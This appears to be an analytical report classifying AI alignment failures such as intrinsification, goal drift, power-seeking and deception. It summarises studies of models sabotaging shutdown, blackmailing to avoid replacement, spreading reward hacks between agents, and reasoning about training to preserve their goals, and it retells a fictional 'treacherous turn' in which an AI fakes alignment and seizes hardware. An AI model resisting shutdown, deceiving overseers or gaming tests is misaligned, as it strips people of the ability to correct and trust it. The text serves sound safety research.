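In the last row, the two things have a common cause, and neither causes the other. The 2019 paper also counts this as proxy alignment. If intrinsification is defined as a means becoming an end, it leads to side-effect alignment. Looser definitions require only that something regularly accompanies or predicts reward, as dust in the bag reliably accompanies a clean floor without being a means to it. On those definitions, intrinsification can lead to any of the types in the table.

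### Where the error enters

The case for calling intrinsification a learned-goal error, at least when the reward is correct, depends on four premises:

1. The reward pays for what the developers want.
2. The means earns nothing by itself.
3. In some new setting, the trained system competently pursues the means at the expense of the end.
4. What a system competently pursues across settings is its learned goal.

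If all four are true, the specified objective matches the intended goal and the learned goal matches neither.

The first premise seems to hold for the maze. The researchers wanted the agent to open chests and rewarded it for doing so. The lack of a penalty for wasted time could be called a flaw, but, as with the cleaning robot and the plants, it gave the agent no reason to fetch useless keys.

The second premise can easily fail in practice. Suppose the developers had tried to speed up training by rewarding the agent with a tenth of a point per key. In a maze with ten keys, the agent would earn a full point for collecting them all, as much as for opening a chest. Its detours would then result from a specification error, like the boat's circling in the lagoon, although a video of the agent could look exactly the same as if it had intrinsified collecting keys. Before describing a system as having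 intrinsified something, one therefore has to check that training did not reward it directly.

The third premise requires the system to give something up for the means. Collecting spare keys on the way to a chest is weak evidence for it, but the agent in the maze lost time, and sometimes chests, by collecting keys.

The fourth premise is more open to dispute, because an agent that still pursued only chests might behave the same way if it falsely believed that more keys would help. A miser who hoards because he expects a famine has not intrinsified money, and one could test his motive by showing him a full granary and seeing whether he stops. A small network may not have separate beliefs and goals, in which case there may be little difference between wanting keys and wrongly treating them as useful. The difference could matter a great deal in a system that understands language, since telling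 it the facts would correct a false belief but not an unwanted goal. Either way, the fault arose in what the system learned from a correct score, so it is not a specification error.

### A high value is not yet a goal

The 0.9 in the worked example is only a prediction, and a system with exactly the right goal would make the same one, because a key really is worth 0.9 when there is a chest around the corner. Good planning involves assigning high values to useful means, so a developer who found such a value inside a network would learn nothing about the network's ends.

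The value estimate and the behaviour can also differ. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with a "critic" that estimates value and an "actor" that chooses actions. In a platform game called CoinRun, the critic gave the highest value to standing at the end wall, but the actor ran straight through it. The learned goal, in this report's sense, therefore has to be inferred from the behaviour, and temporal-difference learning explains only how that behaviour might have arisen.

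Once a maze has no chests left, the right value for another key is zero. A table with a separate entry for every situation would have to learn that from experience. A network instead estimates the value of an unfamiliar maze from its resemblance to familiar ones, and in every familiar maze another key was worth having. The worked example becomes intrinsification only when the network still assigns a high value to keys in a maze with no chests left and acts on it.

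### Whether more training removes it

Another objection is that a goal that reduces reward cannot survive long under training. Bostrom compares the conscious self in humans to a village elder with no physical strength. The elder can overrule the tribe for a while, but he will eventually lose his position if his decisions keep turning out badly. Similarly, the value of a useless key halved on every run for as long as learning continued.

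But training corrects a mistake only if the mistake lowers the agent's reward. In mazes with too few keys, collecting every key doesn't lower reward, so training on more of these mazes would only reinforce the habit. To unlearn it, the agent needs to train on enough mazes with too many keys.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) used their own version of the game to measure how many telling mazes training must include to stop agents from chasing surplus keys. Their ordinary mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, and their telling mazes had 10 keys and 3 chests. They varied the share of telling mazes in training from 0.001 percent to 10 percent and tested each agent only on telling mazes. With standard training, the agents kept chasing surplus keys unless about 10 percent of the training mazes were telling ones. In a simpler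 game, where a mouse had to go for the cheese rather than the dish it usually lay on, about 1 percent was enough. Training for much longer on that game made the agents only slightly more robust.

Their first theorem shows why including a small share $p$ of telling mazes can fail. If scores run from 0 to 1, an agent that plays perfectly in ordinary mazes and as badly as possible in telling ones loses at most $p$ on average. If training stops once the agent is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible average, and $p \le \varepsilon$, then training may stop with the wrong goal in place. For instance, if $p = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 0.02$, an agent can do as badly as possible in every telling maze and still score well enough for training to stop. The theorem shows only that this can happen. Whether it does depends on which goals are easier for the network to learn.

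The discount can weaken the correction further. In the original experiment $\gamma$ was 0.999, so a 100-step detour for useless keys would reduce the discounted value of the last chest by only about a tenth. An agent that always reaches the last chest eventually loses little discounted reward by collecting extra keys.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried a more promising kind of training, in which a second algorithm looks for mazes with high "regret", the gap between the agent's score and the best score it could have achieved. If the agent ignores chests in favour of keys, the algorithm keeps bringing back the mazes where this lowers its score the most. The researchers prove that an agent whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum will also score within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible on any mix of the available mazes.

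In practice, this worked least reliably in the keys and chests game. The algorithm needs the best score the agent could have achieved in a maze, and one version estimated this from the best score the agent had ever achieved there. An agent that always wastes time on keys may never score well, so the estimate can be too low. With this estimate, the most flexible of the search methods did worse than standard training. When the researchers instead calculated the true best score for each maze, the same method prevented the error at every non-zero share of telling mazes they tried. They could calculate it because the mazes are simple enough to solve exactly, unlike most real tasks.

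Further training can remove an intrinsified goal if it includes situations where pursuing the means doesn't achieve the end, the reward is correct in those situations, and the weights can still change. Developers who don't know what the system has learned to pursue may not know which situations to include.

### Power as an intrinsified goal

The overview's main concern about intrinsification is that a system could come to seek power as an end rather than a means. This could happen if gaining power repeatedly went along with completing its tasks and earning reward. The system would then seek power in general, not just the kinds that helped with the task at hand. Hendrycks considers power-seeking dangerous when it serves an unwanted goal or when power itself becomes one, but not bad in itself, since a well-aligned system might need resources for purposes people approve of.

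Suppose a job needs ten hours on a rented server. A system that uses the server only as a means to finish the job will stop renting it after ten hours, but one that has intrinsified computing resources will keep renting after the job is done, much as the agent in the maze kept collecting keys.

Power may be a harder case than keys. Keys are useful in one game, and a developer can easily build mazes with too many of them. Money, access and computing power help with so many tasks that training on more kinds of task might strengthen the association instead of breaking it. Developers would have to include tasks where extra resources are useless or harmful, and reward the system for leaving them alone.

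However, the mechanism requires the system to gain power repeatedly during training and to earn more reward as a result. A model trained on self-contained mathematics questions gets little practice at this. Training on long tasks with budgets, accounts and other agents would provide much more. Even then, extra resources stop helping at some point in many such tasks, and a system that uses steps to acquire them may score worse. The overview presents intrinsified power as a possibility, and the maze experiment supports the general mechanism much better than its application to power.

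### Survival and language models

Language models complicate the question because they may have copied an end directly from their pre-training text, which contains many examples of people who want to stay alive and get rich. A model that imitates those people might protect itself even if survival had never helped it earn a reward. Self-preservation would still be an unwanted learned goal in that case, but not one produced by intrinsification.

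To test whether a model wants survival as an end, researchers have to remove its reasons for wanting it as a means. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of Palisade Research gave models a simple task and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. Several models sometimes sabotaged the shutdown, even when explicitly told not to interfere, and in some cases did so in up to 97 percent of runs. But staying on was a means to finishing the task, so a model that cared too much about the task and not at all about itself would be expected to do the same. The rate of sabotage also depended on how strongly the prompt suggested that the model's own survival was at stake, which is some evidence that the models had a separate concern with survival or were playing a familiar role.

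Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) came closer to separating survival as a means from survival as an end. The researchers put models in charge of a fictional company's email and let them learn that the company planned to replace them. In one version the replacement would pursue the same goals, so the models had little reason to preserve themselves as a means to those goals. Some still resorted to blackmail. This is better evidence of survival as an end, though the scenario was contrived and resembles many stories about threatened machines.

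Neither experiment followed a model through training, so neither could show a means becoming an end. A closer equivalent of keys and chests would train a model on tasks where extra resources help, then test copies from before and after that training on tasks where extra resources don't help. If only the later copies kept acquiring resources after being told they had enough, and did worse on the task as a result, intrinsification would be a good explanation.

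## How goal drift differs from a wrong goal

To say that a system's goal has drifted, one has to know what it pursued at two different times, for example by testing copies of a model from before and after training. A wrong goal can be identified by comparing what the system pursues now with what people want, without knowing what it pursued earlier.

Let $I$ be the intended goal and $G_t$ what the system pursues at time $t$. The goal is wrong at time $t$ if $G_t \neq I$, and it has drifted between times 1 and 2 if $G_1 \neq G_2$. As long as $I$ stays the same, a system that drifted must have had a wrong goal at one of the two times, because two different goals can't both be the intended one. But the wrong one may have been the earlier. Suppose the cleaning robot goes on learning in its buyer's home:

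| Goal on the day of sale | Goal a year later | Wrong at the start? | Drift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean floors | Clean floors | No | No |
| Clean floors | Fill the bag | No | Yes, for the worse |
| Fill the bag | Fill the bag | Yes | No |
| Fill the bag | Clean floors | Yes | Yes, for the better |

The 2023 overview describes goal drift as later AIs ending up with goals that people would not endorse, which covers only changes for the worse. A neutral definition is more useful because it also covers the last row of the table, the change developers want when they retrain a misbehaving model.

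A goal can also become wrong without drifting. If the buyer has a baby and now wants quiet more than clean floors, a robot whose goal stays the same has the wrong goal, but only because $I$ has changed.

### One name for several processes

The overview uses "goal drift" for people who pick up new tastes, for Germany in the 1930s and the American Red Scare, and for AI agents. The simplest case for AI is an agent that keeps learning after its release. Its weights change, so one can compare the agent before and after. Hendrycks and colleagues note that drift requires systems to keep adapting, and they expect this to happen because people will want systems that improve with use. They also have in mind the arrival of new systems with different designs and data, which could change the goals in use without any system changing its own goal.

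Goals may spread through a population of agents by imitation, which changes the agents that imitate, or by selection, which need not change any agent. Suppose a company has 100 customer-service agents, of which 90 are frank with customers and 10 flatter them. Flattery increases sales, so every month the company replaces all the agents, making three copies of each flatterer for every two of each frank agent. The flatterers' share rises from 10 percent to 46 percent after five months and 86 percent after ten, even though no individual agent's goals have drifted.

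The shifts in human societies are different again because nobody built Germany or the United States to a specification, so there was no intended goal to depart from. Calling such a shift a drift for the worse is a moral judgement about the new values. If people's values shift while they are using AI, the standard for judging the AI shifts too.

Research on language models has since used "goal drift" in a sense the overview doesn't discuss, in which the weights stay fixed. An agent gets its goal as a written instruction, then works for hours. As its context, the text it takes into account at each step, fills up with messages and its own earlier actions, the agent may stop following the instruction. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines goal drift as a temporary subgoal coming to dominate the overall task, as when an agent keeps researching a topic after it has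 found what it needs. In a team, the equivalent might be a checker that restricts which answers it admits so tightly that it rejects good ones. Unlike the other kinds of drift, this kind should disappear if someone clears the context and gives the instruction again.

### When intrinsification is drift

The agent that collected useless keys was no longer learning in the test mazes, so it pursued surplus keys as strongly in the first maze as in the last. Its goal was already wrong at the end of training and did not drift after that, but it may have drifted during training if the agent at some point fetched keys only to open chests.

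If the same agent had kept learning in use and had begun to hoard keys only then, it would have both intrinsified a means and drifted after release. The overview discusses intrinsification under goal drift, which fits this second case better. Developers could in principle catch intrinsification that was complete before release by testing the agent beforehand, but they would need to keep testing after release to catch intrinsification that happens later.

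### Drift without a training objective

Sorting failures into specification errors and learned-goal errors requires a specified objective that stays fixed during the comparison. A system that developers train once and then freeze has one. For an agent that keeps learning, the comparison still works if something keeps scoring it, though the answer applies only to a particular time. Suppose the robot learns from its owner's ratings. If the owner starts giving high ratings for a full bag, the robot's new interest in flowerpots comes from a specification error. If the owner rates only the floors and the robot drifts towards flowerpots anyway, that is a learned-goal error.

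Selection is harder to fit in. One could reasonably treat the company's sales as the specified objective and the whole population of agents as the system in training, which would make the spread of flattery a specification error, much like the boat's circling. But the "learned goal" would then belong to a population, and no one would have chosen the objective as a statement of what they wanted. When agents imitate each other, or a society's values change, there may be nothing that serves as the objective.

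An agent that loses track of its instructions over a long context was trained on an objective, but that training ended before anyone wrote the instructions. Neither the outer nor the inner error is defined as a gap between instructions and behaviour, which is what has gone wrong here. Training might still explain why the model loses track so easily, perhaps because it rewarded only short tasks, but not why the model drifted in this conversation and towards this particular goal.

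### Measuring drift in one agent

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, had four language models manage a portfolio at a fictional firm. The agent's goal, set in the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before anything else), was either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. No stock served both goals. The researchers then used news articles and emails to pressure the agent toward the other goal, without ever directly instructing it to change.

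The main drift score takes the share of available budget an agent invested in the right stocks without this pressure and subtracts the share it invested under pressure. If the share was 80 percent without pressure and 60 percent with it, the score is 0.2. If the share was higher under pressure, the score is zero, so it measures only drift for the worse. The score compares two runs rather than one agent at two times. Arike and colleagues averaged the scores over 20 random variations.

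When the prompt only stated the goal, agents told to maximize profits had drift scores between 0.51 and 0.93, and agents told to cut emissions had scores between 0.25 and 0.37. The two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted furthest from profits, with scores above 0.9. But most of the drift went away when the prompt added that this was the agent's "one and only goal" and that it should ignore the other goal. So the high scores may partly reflect a sensible reading of a loosely worded prompt. A human fund manager who received many letters from worried investors might also take them into account.

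Another of their tests is closer to intrinsification. The agent's goal was to cut emissions, but the prompt told it to pursue profits first, as a means to that goal, until the fund reached a certain size. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of making money. Claude 3.5 Sonnet returned to buying low-emission stocks in all 240 runs, even after 64 steps, although in the hardest conditions it was slightly slow to sell its old holdings.

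An agent that fails this test keeps doing what it was doing before. It resembles the agent in the maze, except that it got the means from an instruction rather than from repeated rewards. Arike and colleagues call the test a way to study early indicators of intrinsification, which seems about right.

They also tested what caused the drift. Filling the context with one endlessly repeated token, to the same length as the profit-making phase, produced much less drift, so length alone did not explain it. When they replaced the agent's earlier messages with random strings, drift increased with the number of strings. The agents seem to have been imitating their own past output, though most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant. The second test also shows a weakness in the drift score, because an agent that copied the random strings and stopped trading would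 get the maximum score without having acquired a rival goal.

### Inherited drift and the pull of older values

Newer models did much better on the original test. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) used a clearer prompt and found essentially no drift over 30 steps of pressure in any model except GPT-4o mini, included for comparison. But when newer models took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and generally made it worse. Only GPT-5.1 was consistently resistant across all the stock-trading tests. Most models recovered better in a second environment, which involved ranking patients in an emergency room, so the effect depends a good deal on the task.

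A model that takes over a run halfway has no earlier goal of its own in that run to drift from. It continues a run that has already drifted, which is a very small case of imitation in a group. Some of the measured drift may also have been unfinished work. In one test, several models put new money into the right stocks but did not sell the wrong ones they had inherited. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the prompt told the models to use the whole budget, including existing holdings. In another test, GPT-5-mini kept fully to its goal only when the prompt stated that requirement explicitly.

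They also changed the system prompt partway through a run, from maximizing profits to cutting emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept maximizing profits. This counts as drift if we measure the agent's distance from its current instruction, but not if we compare the agent at two times, because only the instruction changed.

In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026), Saebo, Gibson and colleagues gave coding agents 12 tasks in a row and told them to prioritise one value over another. In one version, the agents were told to save time by skipping a repeated security check, while comments in the code contained arguments for security. GPT-5 mini followed the instruction at first, but by the ninth task it was violating the instruction in all ten runs. It showed no comparable drift when it was told to prioritise security and the comments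 contained arguments for speed.

The most likely explanation is that training had already made GPT-5 mini favour secure code, and that the comments gradually overcame an instruction to do otherwise. In that case, the agent drifted from its assigned goal towards its learned one, which did not change. Whether this is a failure depends on whose intentions count. The person who wrote the instruction would think so, but the model's developers might welcome it. Drift can also make a model less cautious. Grok Code Fast 1 was instructed to protect users' privacy, but comments about lost accuracy sometimes led it to export their data without anonymizing it.

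### How cheating spreads between agents

Vaid (2026) tested something much closer to the worry in the overview about agents that imitate each other, in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, with each agent counted once for every round it worked. Each agent got a problem from ImpossibleBench with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade tricks such as writing code that recognizes the test and returns the expected answer. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or stop and report the fault.

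Most of the experiments used one model, gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before they had any teammate's work to see. Vaid traced this difference to a sentence in the team instructions saying that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Lone agents given that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, compared with 4 of 68 for team agents who were not given it.

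Seeing a cheat had an even larger effect. After a teammate's cheat appeared in the shared record with the label "accepted", 94 percent of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. In a separate experiment, copying fell from 96 to 68 percent with an added line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Vaid also had an AI reviewer check submissions before they entered the record. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated anyway.

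Vaid then placed a single persistent cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where every agent could see the work of six neighbours and nothing carried an "accepted" label. On one problem, with honest agents silent, the share of cheats grew from 11 percent in the first round to 30 percent three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings, it reached only 12 percent. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time and the others 2 percent. That contrast is weaker evidence than the experiments with labels, because who had a cheating neighbour depended mostly on how cheating spread rather than on the researcher. On the other problem, none of the 3,055 submissions broke the rule, so a cheater in the network doesn't always cause cheating to spread.

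The models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test in all of them. Vaid warns against reading too much into the ranking, because in another group's experiment an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

### Changed goals or changed behaviour

The agents' weights never changed in these experiments, so any new goal could have existed only in the context. Vaid offers two explanations for the copying, and neither requires a new goal. An "accepted" label may act as permission, so that an agent that wants to hand in acceptable work changes its view of what is acceptable but keeps the same goal. Or the agent may have wanted to pass the test all along, and the cheat showed it how. The labels' effect supports the first explanation, but many agents also copied rejected cheats, which supports the second. Plain imitation,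 of the kind that Arike and colleagues suspected, could also explain some of the copying.

The best evidence for something more lasting comes from agents that went on to a second problem with an empty record. In the same conversation, 70 percent of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on the new problem, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen nothing. A goal may have carried over, but a belief that cheating was acceptable would explain the result equally well, because the accepted cheat was still in the conversation. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 percent, a gap that could easily be chance with 168 agents in each group.

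On balance, the experiments show that behaviour can spread through a group quickly and against explicit instructions, but they don't show that any agent's goals changed. Even so, if the shared record outlasts the agents, each new agent may read it and cheat, and the group will keep cheating whatever its members would have done alone. If developers later used a record full of accepted cheats as training examples, the cheats would become part of the next model's specified objective, and their effect could be permanent. Vaid leaves open whether this would happen.

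Real incidents are harder to interpret than the experiments. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a swarm of agents in which unwanted behaviour seems to have spread through a message board. But an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat, so the board may have done more to gather and encourage agents inclined to cheat than to convert honest ones.

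### Goals that resist change

A system might also act to keep its goals as they are. In October 2026, Højmark and Newman of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, reported a possible early sign of this in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*. While reading transcripts of routine tests, they noticed that the model occasionally considered how its actions might affect later training. For example, it sometimes reasoned that a bad action now could be reinforced and make similar actions more likely in future. Nothing in the tests mentioned training or future models, and the researchers had not tried to prompt such thoughts.

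They call this "update-aware reasoning", and it could help a model preserve a goal. Suppose a model wants to fill the bag, but works out that going for the flowerpots during training would lead its developers to correct it. If it cleans only floors until training ends, the developers' score gives the training algorithm nothing to correct. The model would then have a wrong goal and no drift, as in the third row of the table above, partly because of its own reasoning.

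In the transcripts, GLM-5.3 seemed to believe that the goals it was protecting were the ones its developers wanted. If it was right, its reasoning might prevent drift for the worse. Højmark and Newman worry that a model could use the same reasoning equally well to protect a bad goal. Menon and colleagues raise a related concern that an agent that is hard to distract over long tasks may also be hard to correct.

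The evidence is still limited. A model that reasons about future training has not necessarily changed its behaviour as a result, and the transcripts came from tests, so they can't show that any goal survived a training run that would otherwise have altered it. Højmark and Newman guess that this reasoning developed during reinforcement learning, as the model learned to think about how its developers would score it. They argue that researchers need to look for the reasoning throughout training, not only in the finished model, to find out whether this is right.

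## Power-seeking and deception as outcomes with several origins

If a model hid a bad goal until its training ended, as Højmark and Newman worry one might, the 2023 overview would class this as deception. If the model then copied itself to a server that its developers couldn't reach, that would be power-seeking. The developers could apply both labels correctly and still not know whether the reward had taught the model that goal or had merely failed to rule it out.

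Hendrycks and colleagues partly recognise this. They present proxy gaming and goal drift as ways of losing control over the goals that AIs pursue, but add that an unintended goal need not be a problem as long as people have enough power to prevent any harm the system attempts. Power-seeking could remove that safeguard, and deception could defeat the monitoring people need to know when to use it. Both therefore affect how much harm an unintended goal can do, regardless of how the goal arose.

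### Why power helps with most goals

The overview borrows the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of a robot that has to fetch coffee. The robot can't do so if someone switches it off, so even this trivial task gives it a reason to keep itself running. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) starts from Bostrom's 2012 general statement of the idea, which is that some things, such as staying switched on, money and computing power, would improve an agent's chances of success across many different final goals and situations.

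Seeking such things need not involve an error. OpenAI once trained agents to play hide-and-seek and rewarded the hiders only for staying hidden. The hiders learned to move blocks and lock them in place as shelters, which helped them hide, as the researchers wanted.

Thorstad also examines a theorem by Elliott Thornley about agents that can influence their own off switch. In a simplified version, an agent expects to achieve $U$ if it keeps running and $P$ if someone shuts it down. The chance of a shutdown is $g$ if the agent leaves the switch alone, and a smaller chance $f$ if it interferes. Its gain from interfering is

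$$\big[fP + (1-f)U\big] - \big[gP + (1-g)U\big] = (g-f)(U-P)$$

Suppose the coffee robot has a 90 percent chance of delivering the coffee if it stays on and no chance otherwise. If interfering cuts the risk of a shutdown from 30 to 10 percent, it raises the robot's chance of delivering the coffee by 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, or 18 percentage points. The goal affects this calculation only through $U$ and $P$. A robot whose goal is to collect soil in its bag would also gain by interfering, as long as it expected to collect more soil while switched on.

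The theorem assumes that the agent cares only about results, not about whether it tampered with the switch. Thorstad points out that preferences can be more complicated. His dog would rather eat whatever it has picked up on a walk, but drops it when asked. A robot could likewise want to deliver coffee and still prefer to stop when someone tells it to. If the robot itself counted tampering as a loss of $c$, it would tamper only when $(g-f)(U-P)$ exceeded $c$.

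Thorstad has two further objections to using this argument as evidence of existential risk. An agent may have many goals at once, including respect for what people want, and the fact that survival helps with one of them doesn't show that it helps with all of them together. The argument also has to hold when the agent's own actions would cause a catastrophe, which would ruin many goals. For example, a robot that wants to fetch coffee every morning needs there to be coffee. These are good reasons to doubt that capable systems will resist shutdown whatever their goals, but they don't cast much doubt on the weaker claim that many different wrong goals could lead a system to resist.

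Arguments about AI takeover often don't specify where the wrong goal came from. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) summarises Dung's argument that a misaligned AI will try to disempower humanity because doing so is useful for a wide range of objectives. The step from misalignment to power-seeking would apply equally whether the misalignment came from a specification error or a learned-goal error.

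### Power as a means and power as an end

A robot whose only goal is to deliver coffee has no reason to guard its off switch after delivering it, because $U - P$ is then zero. A robot that has intrinsified survival still has a reason, so trying to switch the robot off at that point and seeing whether it resists would distinguish the two cases.

Even when a robot blocks its switch purely as a means, there are several places where the fault could lie:

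| Why the robot blocks its switch | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|
| Training rewarded coffee and included no penalty for blocking the switch | Specification error |
| Training penalised blocking the switch, but every switch was red and this one is green | Learned-goal error |
| The owner told it to bring coffee "whatever happens" | The instruction, perhaps with no error in training |

If the robot values survival as an end even though nobody rewarded survival, that is also a learned-goal error. The owner would see the same blocked switch in every case. But adding a penalty would help only if one was missing, and training with switches of other colours would help only if the robot had learned the wrong rule about switches.

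### The hand that seemed to grasp a ball

One of the overview's two examples of deception by AI is the simulated hand that earned approval by moving between a camera and a ball, so that it only seemed to hold the ball. Hendrycks's textbook uses the same case to illustrate limits to supervision, which it treats as a cause of proxy gaming. Both descriptions are fair, since the hand created a false belief because people rewarded what they saw through one camera. A second camera might have corrected this specification error.

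Whether the hand deceived anyone depends on the definition. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, define deception as a mismatch between what a model represents internally and what it outputs, which excludes behaviour that simply surprises people. A network that controls a simulated hand probably has no representation of what a viewer believes, so on their definition this was probably not deception. If the researchers had moved the camera and the hand had promptly moved into the new line of sight without more training, there would be a better case that its behaviour took the viewer into account. Without such evidence, looking for a hidden motive because of the label "deception" would waste time that could go into improving the feedback.

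The overview's other example is CICERO, which Meta trained to play the strategy game Diplomacy. Grey and Segerie describe how it promised to support England while secretly arranging with Germany to attack. Winning at Diplomacy often requires betrayal, so CICERO's lies served the intended goal if Meta wanted only wins. A score for winning was incomplete only if Meta also wanted honest play.

### The Treacherous Turn

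In the overview's story "Treacherous Turn", a company trains a system in long, open-ended virtual environments to make it good at planning. The system eventually understands that it is an AI in training. The company tests whether it takes more power than a task requires, copies biases from its data or otherwise misbehaves, and trains it further whenever it fails. In the end the system passes, but only because it has learned to fake good behavior, and its actual goal is to preserve itself.

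After its release, the system is very helpful, since it understands that people would shut down an unhelpful one. Users come to trust it, so they give it more power and supervise it less. Once shutting it down would be extremely disruptive, it secures some of its hardware and begins to pursue goals that people wouldn't approve of.

The story begins with a learned-goal error. The company rewarded good behaviour, and the system behaved well, but it did so in pursuit of a goal that nobody had asked for. It used deception to protect that goal from further training, and later sought power to protect it from the users. Both were means to survival, which the system pursued as an end in itself. The wrong goal did little harm while people could easily have switched the system off, as the overview's remark about power would suggest.

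The same plot could begin with a specification error. Suppose the virtual environments had given the system a point for every day it kept running, as a crude measure of reliability. The company would then have rewarded self-preservation directly, and everything after the release could happen as before. In this version the company would have to correct the reward, whereas in the original it would have to find situations in which a system with the goal of being helpful would behave differently from one with the goal of surviving.

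### Cause on one axis, path on the other

In 2022, members of DeepMind's safety team reviewed well-known accounts of how misaligned AI could lead to an existential catastrophe and sorted them along two axes, separating the origin of a failure from its outcome. The first axis is the technical cause, which can be specification gaming, goal misgeneralization or both. The second is the path to catastrophe. Either a misaligned system seeks power, or harm comes from complicated interactions between many systems that people depend on and can't easily stop.

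Applying the scheme requires deciding whether the training feedback was good, meaning that it rewarded exactly the outputs a competent AI with good motives would choose. If the feedback on the actual training data was bad, the failure is specification gaming. If the system performs competently in new situations but pursues the wrong goal, the failure is goal misgeneralization.

The people watching the simulated hand gave bad feedback by this standard, because a well-motivated system would have picked up the ball. The company in the story may have given good feedback, since the definition ignores a system's reasons. A system that is hiding its intentions earns the same reward for a helpful answer as an honest one does.

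The team admits that a single bad data point can change the label. Suppose developers train the key-collecting agent on a million mazes and reward it correctly in all but one, where a bug rewards it for picking up a key. If the agent later hoards keys, this counts as specification gaming under the scheme, although the faulty maze almost certainly made no difference. The developers would have to retrain the agent without the bug to know whether it mattered.

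A more basic difficulty is that people give feedback on what they can observe, and a capable enough system could fake the observations, so no practical feedback could be good in every possible situation. The definition is still usable because it concerns only the feedback that developers gave on the training data. But developers may not know whether that feedback was good until someone discovers that the system faked what they observed.

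The overview's items fit the two axes unevenly:

| Item | Technical cause | Path |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy gaming of a training reward | Specification gaming | Either |
| Intrinsification under a correct reward | Goal misgeneralization | Either |
| Goal drift after training | Varies, and sometimes neither | Either |
| Power-seeking as a means | Either or both | A system that seeks power |
| Deception | Either or both | Often part of power-seeking |

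The table omits power as an end because the team defines the power-seeking path as seeking power for the sake of something else. A system that wanted power for its own sake would have a wrong goal, and that goal's origin would belong on the cause axis. "Power-seeking" can thus mean either a wrong goal or a result of one.

Five of the accounts the team reviewed involved both technical causes and a power-seeking system. The team notes that these accounts would still hold if one of the causes were absent, which is good evidence that the cause can't be inferred from the outcome. It found no account in which goal misgeneralization led to catastrophe through many interacting systems, and treats this as a possible gap in the literature.

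Researchers disagree about whether deception requires a power-seeking planner. Training on human ratings can directly favour answers that mislead the raters, and a system could learn to give such answers without any wider plan. If businesses then handed much of the economy to systems like this, the result could still be disastrous. One researcher guessed that a catastrophe from misaligned AI was about 20 times as likely to involve explicit deception as not. The two sides are closer than this estimate implies, because even a system that deceives explicitly might compute a reason to deceive without anything like a conscious plan.

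### How other overviews sort the same risks

Later overviews have not agreed on how to classify power-seeking and deception. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out Google DeepMind's plans for systems that match or exceed highly skilled adults at most mental work. They sort risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, according to the kind of remedy each needs. They treat deception as a form of misalignment, which can arise from specification gaming or goal misgeneralization. They leave goal drift for future work.

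Shah and colleagues are mainly concerned about deceptive alignment, in which a system knowingly pursues a long-term goal that people don't want and disempowers them to achieve it. They argue that this requires specification gaming, goal misgeneralization and greater capability together. Flawed rewards reinforce habits such as gaining influence and hiding bad behaviour. Misgeneralization could turn one of the goals that fit the training data into a long-term goal, and better planning would let the system pursue it in new situations. They consider specification gaming very common and better planning very likely. They are least sure about misgeneralization producing long-term goals, which they rate anywhere from very unlikely to plausible.

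Shah and colleagues use one example to illustrate both a bad reward and goal misgeneralization, which makes it hard to classify. Developers reward a coding system for the number of its changes that they deploy, and it learns to get changes deployed instead of writing good code. The system learns to pursue almost exactly what the reward measures, so the clearest gap is between the reward and what the developers wanted. The case still counts as misgeneralization because their definition covers any unintended goal that fits the training data and leads to bad behaviour in new situations. That can include a goal the system learned correctly from a flawed reward.

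Grey and Segerie put deception and power-seeking under "dangerous capabilities", next to agency and the ability to self-replicate. They cover specification gaming and the treacherous turn in a separate part on misalignment. This sensibly distinguishes being able to deceive from having a reason to. Power-seeking fits less well under capabilities, because they define it as a tendency. They also divide alignment into problems of specification, generalization and instrumental subgoals, but note that many people treat the last as part of generalization.

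*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) instead classifies power-seeking and self-preservation as motives, and deception as a behaviour that can weaken outside control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) separates the capabilities that could undermine control from propensities, meaning how often and why systems use those capabilities. A test of how well a model can lie measures a capability. Researchers would need a second test to find out whether it lies without being asked to, and a third to find out what in its training caused it to.

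The *International AI Safety Report 2026* comes closest to the inner-outer split by distinguishing misspecification from misgeneralisation, but it discusses sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, as a threat to people's ability to make informed decisions. Grey and Segerie treat sycophancy as a kind of deception, while Shah and colleagues treat it as misalignment. Both suggest that it arises because people reward answers that match their own views. Developers could look for this pattern in the training data.

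### Tracing shutdown resistance to its origin

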